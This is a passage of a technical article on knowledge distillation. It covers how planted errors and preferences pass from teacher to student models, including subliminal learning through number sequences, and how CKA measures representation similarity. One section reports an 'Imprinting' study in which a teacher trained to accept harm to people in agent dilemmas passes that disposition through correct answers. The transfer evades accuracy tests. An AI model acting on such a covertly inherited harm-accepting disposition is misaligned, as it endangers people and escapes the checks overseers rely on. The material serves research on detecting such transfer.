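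A student that already makes the error occasionally can pick it up much sooner. Li and colleagues prepared Qwen3 students with different starting rates and trained them for the usual 42 steps. The error rate rose by 1.0 point from a start of 0.051%, but by 11.7 points from a start of 0.11%. For the 4B Qwen3.5 student, the threshold lay between 0.087% and 0.33%.

The error can even reach a student that never makes it, through a related decision that the student makes often. The researchers prepared a student that tended to run past the eighth item and never stopped before it. Training with reverse KL got it to close the list after the eighth item, but also raised its rate of closing after the seventh by 9.0 points. A placebo teacher, trained on uncut lists, corrected the overrun just as completely but raised early closing by less than 0.1 points. The extra early closing therefore came from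 the planted error rather than from correcting the overrun.

Testing a model with greedy decoding, a common method, may miss the error even after it has spread. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so a student that closes early a fifth of the time still lists all eight items. After forward-KL training, 99.7% of the Qwen3 students' greedy answers were valid, although 13.4% of their sampled answers closed early. Greedy answers did get somewhat worse on Llama and Olmo 3, so the test can sometimes detect the error, but not reliably.

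### What the formulas get wrong

The formulas correctly predict which objective transmits the error quickly and the frequency at which the error levels off, but they get the speed wrong. After being fitted to a different run, the reverse-KL formula predicted a rise of 1.7 points at the normal learning rate and 9.3 at ten times that rate, but Li and colleagues observed rises of 0 and 0.1. The formula also predicted that no student would acquire the error in 210 steps, but three did.

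The decision also did not move more in contexts where the student was already more likely to close early, although the formula predicts that it should. One reason may be that the formula treats each decision separately, while in a real network the same weights affect many decisions, so training on one token can shift the probabilities at another. Li and colleagues therefore claim only that there is a delay and a contrast between the objectives, and they do not propose a law for how long the delay lasts.

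They also found a case in which rarity made no difference. In a mathematics experiment with about 57 times as much training, they looked at 1,248 phrases that the teacher used but the student had not used in 1,024 answers before training. Reverse-KL training closed 97% of the gap between student and teacher for the typical phrase. Most of these phrases consisted of words the student already used, and a phrase missing from 1,024 answers may still be much more likely than the planted error. Even so, the result shows that reverse KL does not always protect students from a teacher's unfamiliar habits.

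### "Tha" for "the"

Mason-Williams and colleagues planted an error in a teacher but also gave its students correct labels during distillation, which the students in the list experiment did not receive. They trained the teacher on Shakespeare text with "the" replaced by "tha" throughout, then distilled it into students using forward KL and labels from the original text. They again varied α, the weight on the teacher. On test prompts containing "th", they counted how often each model completed "tha" or "the". The table shows the results for the first of three teachers, with the student and control figures averaged over ten runs.

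| Model | "tha" | "the" |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted teacher | 454 | 285 |
| Reordered control, no teacher | 105.9 | 665.1 |
| Student, α = 0.1 | 106.0 | 675.5 |
| Student, α = 0.5 | 199.1 | 583.4 |
| Student, α = 0.9 | 436.2 | 343.6 |

The control's 106 completions presumably come from words such as "that". The students closed 95% of the gap between this baseline and the teacher at α = 0.9, 27% at 0.5 and none at 0.1. With the other two teachers, students at α = 0.9 wrote "tha" about 518 times, compared with 534 and 513 for the teachers and about 111 for the controls.

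The loss explains much of this pattern. Suppose the original text always has "e" in a certain context, and write T(a) and T(e) for the teacher's probabilities. The student's best compromise between the label and the teacher is, as before, their weighted average, so it prefers "a" only if

T(a) − T(e) > (1 − α)/α

The right-hand side is 0.11 at α = 0.9, so a moderate preference by the teacher is enough. At α = 0.5 it is 1, which no difference between two probabilities can exceed. If the counts reflect each student's most likely character, the extra cases of "tha" at 0.5 must come mainly from contexts where the original text also sometimes has "a".

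Students at α = 0.1 did converge on the truth in this respect, but the labels supplied it.

### When a student does not inherit an error

An experiment can therefore fail to find a teacher's error in its students for several reasons other than the students tracking reality. The most useful safeguard is a positive control, which shows that the error could have spread under the same conditions. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the clean Qwen3 student directly on the teacher's answers, with the same prompts, learning rate and number of steps as the reverse-KL runs. The student's error rate rose by 10.1 points, so neither its capacity nor the short training budget by itself could explain why reverse KL had no effect.

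Sometimes the positive control fails as well. In a test with lists of names and places, the teacher made a planted error in 14.5% of its answers, but even students trained with forward KL made it in only 0.6%. Li and colleagues attribute this to how rarely the students encountered the relevant decision, and they treat the test as uninformative. In the database test with the wrong number of rows, only one training prompt in eight contained the decision, and forward KL needed about twice the usual budget to transmit the error.

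The measured rate of inheritance also depends on how researchers count errors. One teacher sometimes added the sentence "This query returns the requested information" after a database query. After forward-KL training, the students kept writing after the query in 25% of their answers, yet none of these 1,444 answers contained the teacher's sentence. The students had learned to continue past the query without learning what the teacher wrote there, so a search for the exact sentence would have found no inheritance.

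Checking beforehand that a student never makes an error can take thousands of samples. A Qwen3 student with an error rate of 0.11% is susceptible to reverse KL, but it has about a 41% chance of showing no errors in 800 answers. Researchers would need about 2,700 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error.

These results also complicate the suggestion of planting an unfamiliar true fact beside a false one. In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained a weaker student with reverse KL for 210 steps. Its rankings improved substantially, and it never made the error of closing a list early in 12,000 answers. Better rankings probably required changes to choices the student already made often, while the error required a choice it almost never made. That difference could explain why the student appeared to learn what was right and ignore what was wrong. For a fair comparison, the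 true fact and the false one should be about equally improbable to the student before training. Li and colleagues tested only errors, so they leave open whether rare beneficial behaviour is delayed in the same way.

### A feature that the objective does not ask for

Students can also match their teacher where the training objective doesn't reward it. In *Why Are DMD Students Lazy?*, the student pairs noise with pictures as its teacher does, although the loss compares only the overall distributions of their pictures. The teacher needs several steps to make a picture and the student only one. Suppose the pictures were points on a ring and the noise determined each point's position. A student that moved every point to the opposite side would produce the same ring and have the same loss, but every pairing of noise and point would be different.

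To measure copying, the researchers gave teacher and student the same noise and averaged the squared distance between their outputs. They divided this by the smallest average they could get by re-pairing the two sets of outputs, then subtracted 1. A score of 0 means that no other pairing would bring the outputs closer together. The score was 0.037 for handwritten digits and 8.55 for points scattered over a two-dimensional chessboard pattern, so the chessboard student had reproduced the pattern but largely changed which noise produced which point.

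The researchers suggest that students of image generators can rearrange little without changing the overall distribution. Points in the middle of an evenly filled square can trade places and leave the distribution intact, but almost any movement near an edge changes its shape. Two observations fit this explanation. Students moved closer to the teacher's version of pictures that lay far from the training data, and they copied more from teachers with longer training. As the teacher's training grew from 1,024 to 8,192 steps, the score fell from 1.05 to 0.037. The researchers describe this evidence as mainly correlational.

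The students also started from their teacher's weights, which may have kept them near its pairings. That can't be enough on its own, because the chessboard student started the same way and moved away. A more serious problem is that the pairing may not be arbitrary. The paper cites earlier work in which diffusion models (the type of generator used as the teacher here) learned the same pairings of noise and picture despite having different architectures and being trained separately. If so, the data and the training method largely determine the pairing, so it is a poor marker of any one teacher. Scoring a separately trained diffusion model against the teacher would settle this for the digits. A score near 0.037 would mean that the student's match is no evidence of copying.

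## Traits that pass through data that never mentions them

A false belief or a cut-off list can reach a student because it appears in the teacher's text or probabilities. Cloud, Le and colleagues found that a preference can also reach a student through unrelated text. In their best-known example, a teacher that prefers owls writes lists of numbers, and a student trained on them starts to name the owl as its favourite animal. They first described this effect, which they called subliminal learning, in 2025, and *Nature* published the work in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

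### A preference hidden in lists of numbers

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, follow the original procedure closely. They instruct a chat model to love cats, then ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard answers that contain anything other than correctly formatted numbers and keep 10,000 of the rest. They train the student, a fresh copy of the same model without the instruction, on these sequences, then ask it 50 questions about its preferences, 100 times each.

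Training a model on lists of numbers might change its favourite animal regardless of where the numbers came from. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) therefore train a control student on numbers that the same model generated under a neutral instruction.

The effect can be large, but it varies a great deal from animal to animal. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026), a model named a cat in 8% of its answers about an animal it loves, while students of its cat-loving version did so in 42%. Nief and colleagues raised one model's mentions of wolves from 8.9% to 50.4%, but had no success with dolphins. According to their summary of the original work, Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but only for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes in the open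 model Qwen2.5-7B.

Cloud and colleagues also found that the preference did not pass to a student built on a different base model. This suggested that the signal depends on something inside the model that teacher and student share. If the preference passed because human text associates certain numbers with cats, as it might associate nine with a cat's nine lives, any model that had read enough of that text could pick it up.

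### Why shared weights pull a student towards its teacher

Cloud and colleagues supported this explanation with a theorem about models that start from the same weights. For the core of the argument, suppose training has moved the teacher's weights by a small amount δ, while the student still has the original weights. For a given input, let J be the table of rates at which each output changes with each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jδ.

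The student's loss is half the squared distance between its outputs and the teacher's. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes its weights by

step = η · JᵀJδ

where Jᵀ is J with rows and columns swapped. To check whether this brings the student closer to the teacher, take the inner product of the step with δ, which means multiplying matching entries and adding them up:

δ · step = η · δᵀJᵀJδ = η · |Jδ|²

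A squared length cannot be negative, so the step never points away from the teacher's. This holds for any input, including lists of numbers and random noise, and therefore for an average over many inputs. Replacing the squared distance with a KL divergence puts an extra matrix between Jᵀ and J, but the result still cannot be negative.

It remains to get from the weights to the trait. Suppose the teacher acquired its trait by a small step of gradient descent on a loss that measures how far it is from having the trait. Then δ = −ε · g, where g is the slope of that loss and ε the size of the step. The student's step changes the same loss by about

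g · step = −(η/ε) · |Jδ|²

which is never positive. The student trains on numbers, yet its first step cannot take it further from the trait, and usually brings it closer.

This guarantee applies to the loss that produced δ, not to every difference between the two models. Suppose a network has one output and two weights, with J = (1, 2), and the teacher's weights move by δ = (3, −1). The output rises by 1 × 3 + 2 × (−1) = 1, so the student's step is η × (1, 2). The inner product of that step with δ is η × (3 − 2), which is positive, consistent with the guarantee. But the student has raised the second weight, which the teacher lowered, so a trait that depended only on that weight would move in the opposite direction from the teacher's.

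The derivation's most important assumption is that the student and teacher start with the same weights. A student with different initial weights has its own table of slopes, K, and the trait contributes η · KᵀJδ to its step. The inner product with δ is then η · (Kδ) · (Jδ), which can be positive or negative. The derivation also assumes that the student takes a single small step by plain gradient descent. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, rescales the step for each weight separately. If it shrank the first part of the step in the example to a tenth, the inner product would be η × (0.3 − 2), and the student would move away from the teacher. The last assumption is that the student learns from the teacher's probabilities, or from enough samples of its text to approximate them.

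*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tests subliminal learning over many training steps with the Adam optimizer. The networks had one output for each of the ten digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to classify handwritten digits using only the digit outputs. The student started from the same initial weights and learned to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. Although the student had trained on no digits or labels, it classified 55% of test digits correctly on average, compared with 10% for guessing.

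At each training step, Kitkana and Arora compared the direction that would best match the teacher's extra outputs with the one that would most improve digit recognition. The two agreed on 78% of steps, but only slightly: their average cosine was 0.0075, where 1 would mean the same direction. To test whether this slight agreement mattered, they removed the shared component whenever it was positive. The student's accuracy fell to 10.1%, but it still matched the extra outputs just as well.

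The assumption that the teacher has moved only a little also has a measurable limit. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) describes a similar experiment that trained teachers at higher and higher learning rates. The students' accuracy rose at first because the teachers had more to pass on, then fell once the teachers' weights had moved too far from the shared starting point.

### How much of the model must be shared

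The theorem gives a condition under which the student is pulled towards the teacher, but it does not prove that nothing else can transmit a trait. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, looked for transfer between models that differ in one known respect at a time. They used variants of Pythia-160M, a small language model, some with the same initial weights but a different order of training data, some with the same order but different weights, and some with neither in common. They also used variants of a second model, OLMo-1B, that differ in their training corpus. (The public Pythia variants that should have differed only in their initial weights turned out to share them, so the researchers trained replacements.)

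In Tang and colleagues' main experiments, the teachers learned to prefer an animal and then wrote number sequences, and the students trained on those sequences. The researchers measured the probability each student gave to that animal as the next word after a question about preferences. Control students trained the same way on numbers from the base model, which had no planted preference. The researchers then counted the students that gave the animal a higher probability than every control did.

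| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median gain among those students (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: everything | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia: initial weights, not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia: data order, not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia: neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo: everything | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo: initial weights, not corpus | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo: corpus, not initial weights | 48% | 3.4 |
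| OLMo: neither | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

The medians in the last column cover only students that beat every control, so they don't estimate how much a typical student gains. A group in which one student in a hundred gained 35 points could have the same median as a group in which all of them did. Among Pythia pairs with neither weights nor data order in common, the median of 0.8 excludes 81% of students. Comparing medians between rows exaggerates the success of groups where few students qualified.

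The counts are better evidence that some transfer occurs. In the same group of Pythia pairs, 5,010 students exceeded every control. When Tang and colleagues randomly reassigned students between the treated and control groups, only 5% of the reshufflings produced more than 586 such students. Every other row also exceeded chance by a wide margin. Transfer therefore does not require a shared start, though sharing the whole model helps greatly. In Pythia, shared initial weights seem to matter more than a shared data order. In OLMo, pairs with the same initial weights but different corpora did no better than pairs with neither in common, a result one would not expect from the theorem alone.

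Some of the strongest transfer between different Pythia models came after the students had trained for so long that they got worse at predicting ordinary text. This damage doesn't explain the transfer, because the controls deteriorated in the same way without acquiring the preference, and weaker transfer was detectable much earlier. But it does mean the strongest transfer may not occur in practice.

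A second set of experiments used on-policy distillation, in which the students trained on their own continuations of ordinary passages of text. The teachers acquired their preference through synthetic document finetuning. Each control student learned from a placebo teacher, the same base model finetuned on synthetic documents that did not mention animals, so any side effects of synthetic document finetuning reached both groups of students.

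With the soft labels, every Pythia student gave the target animal a higher probability than its control did. Students that shared the teacher's base model had no consistent advantage. In a wider test, a preference for bears passed between 26 of 30 pairs of different models, some from different families.

However, these soft labels may reveal the trait. The researchers removed animal words from the passages, but the teacher could still raise the probability of "bear" at places where the student wrote something else. In a variant in which students learned only from the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position, excluding 43 spellings of animal names from the loss greatly reduced the transfer, and almost eliminated it between Pythia models of two different sizes. The teacher's probabilities can thus reveal a trait that the text never mentions, which makes the experiments with sampled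 numbers the stricter test.

A trait can also fail to transfer because the student can't acquire it. Tang and colleagues took snapshots of Pythia models during pretraining and used every snapshot as both teacher and student. After 2,000 steps of pretraining, a model could pass on a preference to later snapshots but could acquire almost none from them. Among finished models, Pythia-160M transmitted its preference to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters but acquired little from any of them. So when an experiment tests a pair of models in only one direction and finds no transfer, the teacher's output may still carry a signal.

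### Opposite dispositions in correct answers

Models are not usually trained on numbers, so *Imprinting* tests whether a teacher's disposition also passes through the kind of data that developers actually use for distillation. Its two teachers are Qwen3-32B models trained on the same 22 scenarios, in which an AI agent can reach its goal only by risking harm to people. One teacher learned to accept the risk and the other to avoid it.

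The original model avoided the harmful option in 51% of new dilemmas of the same kind, the harm-accepting teacher in 25% and the harm-avoiding teacher in 56%. All three were about equally good at answering exam questions and about equally likely to comply with harmful requests, so the planted difference was fairly narrow.

The teachers then answered questions in science and related subjects, reasoning step by step. The researchers kept only the questions that every version of the teacher had answered correctly at least once, with one correct answer per teacher for each question. The two groups' training data therefore differed only in which teachers had written the reasoning.

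| Student | Harm avoidance after the harm-avoiding teacher | After the harm-accepting teacher | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.7% | 31.0% | 27.7 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 51.5% | 28.1% | 23.5 |

The teachers were 31.4 points apart, so the gap between students was 88% as wide as the teachers' gap for Qwen2.5 and 75% as wide for Granite. The Granite result is stronger evidence of transfer across families, because Granite comes from IBM, while Qwen2.5-7B is a different base model from its teachers but belongs to the same family. When the researchers built the two teachers from a Mistral model instead, the differences were smaller, and Granite students hardly differed at all.

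Both groups of Qwen2.5 students picked up their teacher's attitude to risk, and both also improved on exam questions they had not trained on, reaching 56% and 58%. The same training can therefore bring a student closer to reality while also passing on its teacher's traits, and a test of accuracy would detect only the improvement in its answers.

The researchers also looked for the words that carried the disposition. They marked each position where the token in the text was one teacher's most likely next token but not the other's. About 2% of positions were marked, often at ordinary words such as "how" and "rather". Excluding these positions from the training loss cut the gap from 27.7 to 19.6 points for Qwen2.5 and from 23.5 to 9.5 for Granite. Excluding the same number of random positions left gaps of 27.1 and 26.1. The marked positions therefore carried a disproportionate share of the signal,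 but not all of it.

Having a third model paraphrase the answers did not remove the gap either, but it had a side effect. When Ministral-8B paraphrased them, Qwen2.5 students became less harm-avoidant whichever teacher had written the originals, by 27 points for the harm-accepting teacher and 10 for the harm-avoiding one. Opposite teachers are useful here because a comparison with only the untrained student would suggest that the harm-avoiding teacher had taught its student to be less harm-avoidant.

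Written reasoning can carry more meaning than a list of numbers. A teacher that takes risks lightly might describe even a physics problem in slightly different terms, and another model could learn from those differences without sharing any of the teacher's weights. *Imprinting* shows that a disposition passes through correct answers to unrelated questions, but the mechanism may differ from the one in the experiments with numbers.

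### Disputes over what carries the signal

The positions that *Imprinting* masks are called divergence tokens, a term from Schrodi and colleagues, who studied them in number sequences. A teacher that loves owls and one that loves cats would write the same next digit at almost every position. Schrodi and colleagues found that transfer depended on the few positions where the teachers would write different digits, and that masking those positions removed most or all of the transfer.

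Zur and colleagues proposed a rival explanation, that particular numbers transmit the trait. They found that making a model more likely to write "owl" also makes it more likely to write "087", and suggested that training on "087" in turn makes it more likely to write "owl". But Schrodi and colleagues still observed transfer after removing such linked numbers from the data.

Neither proposal explains what the numbers change inside the student. Blank and colleagues argue that the student learns a steering vector, a fixed direction that pushes a model's behaviour towards a trait when added to its activations. They computed the teacher's vector as the average difference between its activations with and without the instruction to love an animal. When they removed this vector from the activations of a teacher that still had the instruction, its numbers passed on almost none of the preference. When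 they added the vector to a teacher without the instruction, its numbers passed on the preference.

Training also shifted the student's activations in a similar direction. Replacing the part of its activations along that direction with the original model's removed more than half of the preference. The account also helps predict which preferences pass to the student. For four of the 16 animals, the vector never made the original model name the animal, and students acquired none of those four preferences.

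This fills a gap in the first-order argument. Many of these experiments give the teacher its trait through an instruction, which leaves its weights unchanged, so δ is zero and the theorem cannot explain any transfer. Adding a fixed vector to a network's activations has the same effect as changing its biases, the weights it adds regardless of input. If an instruction works roughly like such a vector, an instructed teacher behaves as though its weights had changed.

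Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, compared several of these explanations. They gave each teacher one trait from a set of 30 of the same kind, such as colours or cities, and measured how much it raised its student's probability of naming each trait in the set. Adding the teacher's vector to an untrained student predicted these changes best, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.81 across twelve settings. Similarity in how two traits change the teacher's number probabilities had correlations between 0.28 and 0.72. The measures based on linked numbers had correlations close to zero in most settings.

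Nief and colleagues regard the whole effect as an artefact of low-rank adapters (LoRA). LoRA freezes a model's weights and adds the product of two thin matrices to them. The width of these matrices, called the rank, limits how complicated the change can be. As they raised the rank, transfer grew and then shrank, peaking at rank 8 for the cat preference and rank 64 for the eagle preference. It disappeared when they trained all the weights. They suggest that a student with many free parameters can learn the distribution of digits directly, while a more restricted one has to approximate it by taking on the preference.

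The transfer in their experiments was also surprisingly dependent on context. They trained students on the wolf-lover's numbers with a standard instruction saying the model was ChatGPT. At rank 8, students tested with the same instruction named wolves in 97.9% of answers, compared with 0.9% when the instruction correctly told them they were Qwen. A preference tied so closely to one wording is very unlike a belief that a model applies wherever it is relevant.

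The results conflict mainly on which types of training produce transfer. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer with full finetuning, in three chat models, and none with plain gradient descent, which they attribute to a few parameters with outsized gradients. Tang and colleagues report transfer in Pythia-160M with full finetuning and plain gradient descent together, so transfer cannot be limited to adapters. They also cite Nief and colleagues as getting transfer with plain gradient descent at a suitable learning rate, but Blank and colleagues say they could not reproduce a result of this kind. Pythia-160M is much smaller than the other models and has had no chat training. Tang and colleagues also measured the probability of the animal's name, which can detect a shift too small to change many sampled answers. These differences may explain the disagreement, but nobody appears to have varied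 them one at a time.

Researchers also disagree about whether the order of the numbers matters. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in a biased teacher's answers, then replaced every number in another model's sequences with a random draw from these frequencies. The new sequences had no meaningful order and no connection with the prompts, but still produced 40–92% of the original transfer in Pythia, though only 5–36% in OLMo. Cloud and colleagues had found that transfer fell sharply in GPT-4.1 nano when they shuffled a teacher's numbers across its answers, which also preserves the frequencies. Schrodi and colleagues found the same in Qwen and Gemma. The relative importance of frequency and order seems to depend on the model.

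The third disagreement is about whether the student must share the teacher's initialisation. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) implies that it must. It treats the teacher as essentially a random network that turns a preference into meaningless shifts in its output, so only a student with the same random structure could recover the preference from those shifts. Blank and colleagues hold a softer version, in which only some effects of adding a vector are specific to one model, but filtering out everything meaningful leaves mostly those. Tang and colleagues found that numbers could carry preferences between Pythia and OLMo. This weak transfer is incompatible with the strict version but could fit the softer one. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) likewise describes transfer as most consistent within one model, but possible across models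 when the teacher answers a broad range of questions.

### What a favourite animal can show

A student that picks up a preference for owls isn't mistaken, because the preference doesn't contradict any fact about the world. The transfer shows that training pulls the student towards its teacher, even on subjects that never come up in the data. As with the false date of the village bridge, it can't show how strong that pull would be against contrary evidence. A favourite animal has a clear advantage as a marker, because learning about the world gives an unrelated model no reason to converge on the same animal. Any model may still have favourites of its own, so the control has to measure them.

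Students may also pick up only a topic from the teacher, not a preference. Amjith and colleagues trained students on numbers from a teacher that hated cats. These students named a cat as an animal they love in 39% of their answers, almost as often as the 42% for students of a cat-loving teacher. Apparently they had learned that cats are important, rather than good or bad. The result varies by trait. Students of a teacher that loved the colour crimson named it as their favourite in 65% of answers, compared with only 3% for students of a teacher that hated it. An experiment whose teachers all love their animal can't show whether students learned the preference or only the topic.

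The trait that strengthens most in the student may not be the teacher's. In Zhao and Zhong's experiments, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own in 678 of 900 cases. For instance, a teacher that loved emerald raised its student's probability of naming green more than its probability of naming emerald. A test that measures only the planted trait can therefore miss a strong influence.

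Some experiments with small networks involve traits that can be right or wrong. Kitkana and Arora's student networks became better at recognising digits by imitating a teacher's meaningless outputs on noise. The teacher recognised digits correctly, so becoming more like it also brought the students closer to the truth.

Zhang and Chen planted an error instead. They first trained a network to recognise both handwritten digits and items of clothing. From this network they made a teacher that confused trousers with sandals but still read digits correctly. The student started as a copy of the sound network and learned only to match the teacher's digit outputs on pictures of digits. A narrow network with one hidden layer picked up the confusion at about 41% of the teacher's rate, and wider ones at lower rates. Convolutional networks, a standard design for images, picked up practically none of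 it. (A quantum neural network reached 95%.)

To explain the difference, Zhang and Chen estimated how much of the weight change behind the confusion was visible in the digit outputs. It was about 11% for the narrow network and close to zero for the convolutional ones. Hardly any trace of the error reached the students that escaped it, so there was little for them to reject. The narrow network learned the error in place of the correct classification, but its distillation data included no clothing examples that could have corrected it.

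## Comparing a student's representations with its teacher's and with independent models'

Two models can give the same answers while representing the inputs differently, so testing a student's outputs doesn't show how closely its representations resemble its teacher's. Whether interpretability findings carry over from one model to the other depends on this resemblance. To measure it, researchers run the same inputs through both models and compare how their activations are arranged.

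### Two measures of similarity

Comparing activations unit by unit doesn't work, because networks differ in width and the seventeenth unit of one has no particular counterpart in another. Linear CKA compares tables of similarities instead. First subtract each unit's average activation over the n inputs. Then take the inner product of the activations for every pair of inputs i and j, and call the results Kᵢⱼ in one network and Lᵢⱼ in the other:

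CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √( Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ² )

The sums run over all pairs, including each input paired with itself. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, so it equals 1 when they are proportional. Rotating a network's activations or rescaling them all by the same factor does not change CKA.

Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, the main score behind the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, ignores how large the similarities are. Write A(i) for the k inputs nearest to input i in one network, and B(i) for the k nearest in the other:

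Overlap = (1/nk) · Σ (number of inputs that A(i) and B(i) have in common)

If k is 10 and the two sets share three inputs on average, the overlap is 0.3.

Two networks can give every input the same nearest neighbours and still have a CKA below 1. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves this for an idealised model and two contrastive objectives, which train a network to tell related pairs of inputs from unrelated ones. A squared distance of D under one objective becomes 2(1 − e^(−D/2t)) under the other, where t is a temperature. At t = 0.25, squared distances of 0.5, 1 and 2 become about 1.26, 1.73 and 1.96. The distances stay in the same order, so every input keeps its neighbours, but the larger distances shrink relative to the smaller ones.

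This matters for distillation because a distilled student and an ordinarily trained model also have different objectives, so some of the difference between them may have nothing to do with what either has learned about the world. A control student distilled from another teacher has the same objective as the student, which is a further reason to use one.

### Why one score is not enough

High similarity between student and teacher could mean that the student copied the teacher or that both learned what any capable model learns. Telling these explanations apart requires three similarity scores: student–teacher, student–independent and teacher–independent.

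A simple additive model shows how they work together. Suppose each model's representation has a variance of 1 and is the sum of a part that all capable models share, with variance 0.6, and a private part, with variance 0.4. The private parts of the teacher and the independent model are uncorrelated. Write R for the shared part and P for the teacher's private part:

Teacher = R + P

Student = R + 0.5 · P + (a private part of its own, with variance 0.3)

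The student's variance is 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.3 = 1. Its correlation with the teacher is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8, and its correlation with the independent model is 0.6. The gap of 0.2 equals the half of the teacher's private variance that the student copied.

The table adds three other students. One copies none of the teacher's private part. Another also copies none of it, but its shared part has grown to a variance of 0.9. The last copies the teacher's whole private part but keeps the shared part at only half strength.

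| Student | Student–teacher | Student–independent | Teacher–independent | Gap between the first two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies nothing private | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Copies half of the private part | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Copies nothing private, larger shared part | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Copies all of the private part, weaker shared part | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Judged only by similarity to the teacher, the third student looks like a better copy than the fourth, although it copied nothing private and the fourth copied everything. Adding the teacher–independent score doesn't solve the problem, because the third student is closer to the teacher than the independent model is (0.73 against 0.60). The student–independent score shows that the third student has moved closer to capable models in general. Comparing that score with the teacher–independent score shows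 whether a student is closer to those models than its teacher is, like the third, or farther from them, like the fourth.

CKA doesn't add up in this way, because it equals the square of the correlation when the representations in this model have many dimensions and researchers use enough inputs. The second student's scores become 0.64 and 0.36, so the gap is 0.28 instead of 0.20. The gap also depends on how much the models share to begin with. When a student copies half of the private part, the CKA gap is 85% of the private variance if that variance is 0.2, and 40% if it is 0.8. A positive CKA gap can therefore be evidence of copying, but we can't infer from its size what fraction the student copied.

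### An early comparison of image classifiers

Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022), in *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, measured two of the three scores. They trained a small convolutional network, ResNet18, with and without a larger teacher of the same family, ResNet50. They then ran 100 photographs through the teacher and both ResNet18s and computed CKA at seven depths.

The distilled student was more similar to the teacher at corresponding depths than the independent student was. Training the student to match the teacher's output probabilities increased the similarity more than training it to match an intermediate layer. But when the teacher was a transformer, Swin-tiny, the distilled and independent students were about equally dissimilar to it everywhere except at the output layer, even though distillation had improved the student's accuracy. A student can evidently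 benefit from a teacher without taking on its internal organisation, at least when their architectures differ, and a feature found in such a teacher may be absent from the student.

Ojha and colleagues did not compare the two students with each other, so the increase in similarity within the ResNet family could come from copying or from a larger shared part, like the third student's in the table.

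Their tests of behaviour help to decide between the two. They altered images slightly so that the ResNet50 teacher misclassified them. These images also fooled the independent student 44.2% of the time and the distilled students 48–52% of the time. In a pair of VGG networks, the distilled students were again easier to fool with images made for their teacher, but not with images made for an unrelated network. So the distilled students had picked up weaknesses particular to their teacher, rather than simply becoming fragile. A general improvement in their representations would not explain this.

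In a second test, Ojha and colleagues trained a ResNet50 on photographs with randomly altered colours, so that it learned to disregard colour, and then distilled it on ordinary photographs. The teacher gave the same answer before and after a change of colour for 92.5% of images. An independent student did so for 71.3%, and a student trained on the teacher's probabilities did so for 82.1%. Students of a ResNet50 without the colour training scored considerably lower than 82.1%, which indicates that the students of the colour-trained teacher had inherited the property from it. The property is useful because an object's category seldom depends on the lighting, so copying a teacher's particular traits can also make a student's representations more accurate.

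### Chance similarity in wide networks

CKA can be very high for networks that have nothing in common. When a network has many more units than there are inputs, random activations for different inputs are almost perpendicular, so each input resembles only itself. Any two such networks have similar similarity tables, with large numbers on the diagonal and almost nothing elsewhere.

Shi and colleagues give the exact chance level, meaning the average CKA after randomly re-pairing the inputs of the two networks:

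Chance CKA = √( PR(K) · PR(L) ) / (n − 1), where PR(K) = ( Σ Kᵢᵢ )² / Σ Kᵢⱼ²

The participation ratio (PR) measures how many directions the activations effectively use. If m directions have equal variance and the rest have none, PR equals m. For n inputs and random features spread evenly over d dimensions, PR is about nd/(n + d), which makes the chance level of CKA about d/(n + d). With 200 inputs and 4,096 dimensions, that is 4,096/4,296, or 0.95. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a CKA of 0.976 between unrelated random features with 200 inputs and 8,192 dimensions, which matches the approximation to three decimal places.

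A real layer's activations often vary along far fewer directions than the layer has units. If both networks had a participation ratio of 20, the chance level with 200 inputs would be only 0.10. The inflation therefore depends on the layer and the model, so subtracting one constant from every score won't remove it.

If all the features are spread evenly over d dimensions and the true correlation is r, CKA on n inputs is about (r²n + d)/(n + d). For the student that copied half of its teacher's private part, using 200 inputs and 4,096 dimensions gives a student–teacher score of 0.983 and a student–independent score of 0.970. Both look like near-perfect agreement, and the gap between them has shrunk from 0.28 to 0.013.

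Using many more inputs than dimensions reduces the problem. The other remedy is debiased CKA, which discards the diagonal. Set every Kᵢᵢ and Lᵢᵢ to zero, without centring the activations first, and write aᵢ and bᵢ for the sums of row i in the two tables. Then compute

H(K, L) = [ Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ + (Σ aᵢ)(Σ bᵢ) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2 · Σ aᵢbᵢ / (n − 2) ] / ( n(n − 3) )

Debiased CKA = H(K, L) / √( H(K, K) · H(L, L) )

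The second and third terms in H perform the centring. In the random example, this correction lowered the score from 0.976 to 0.001.

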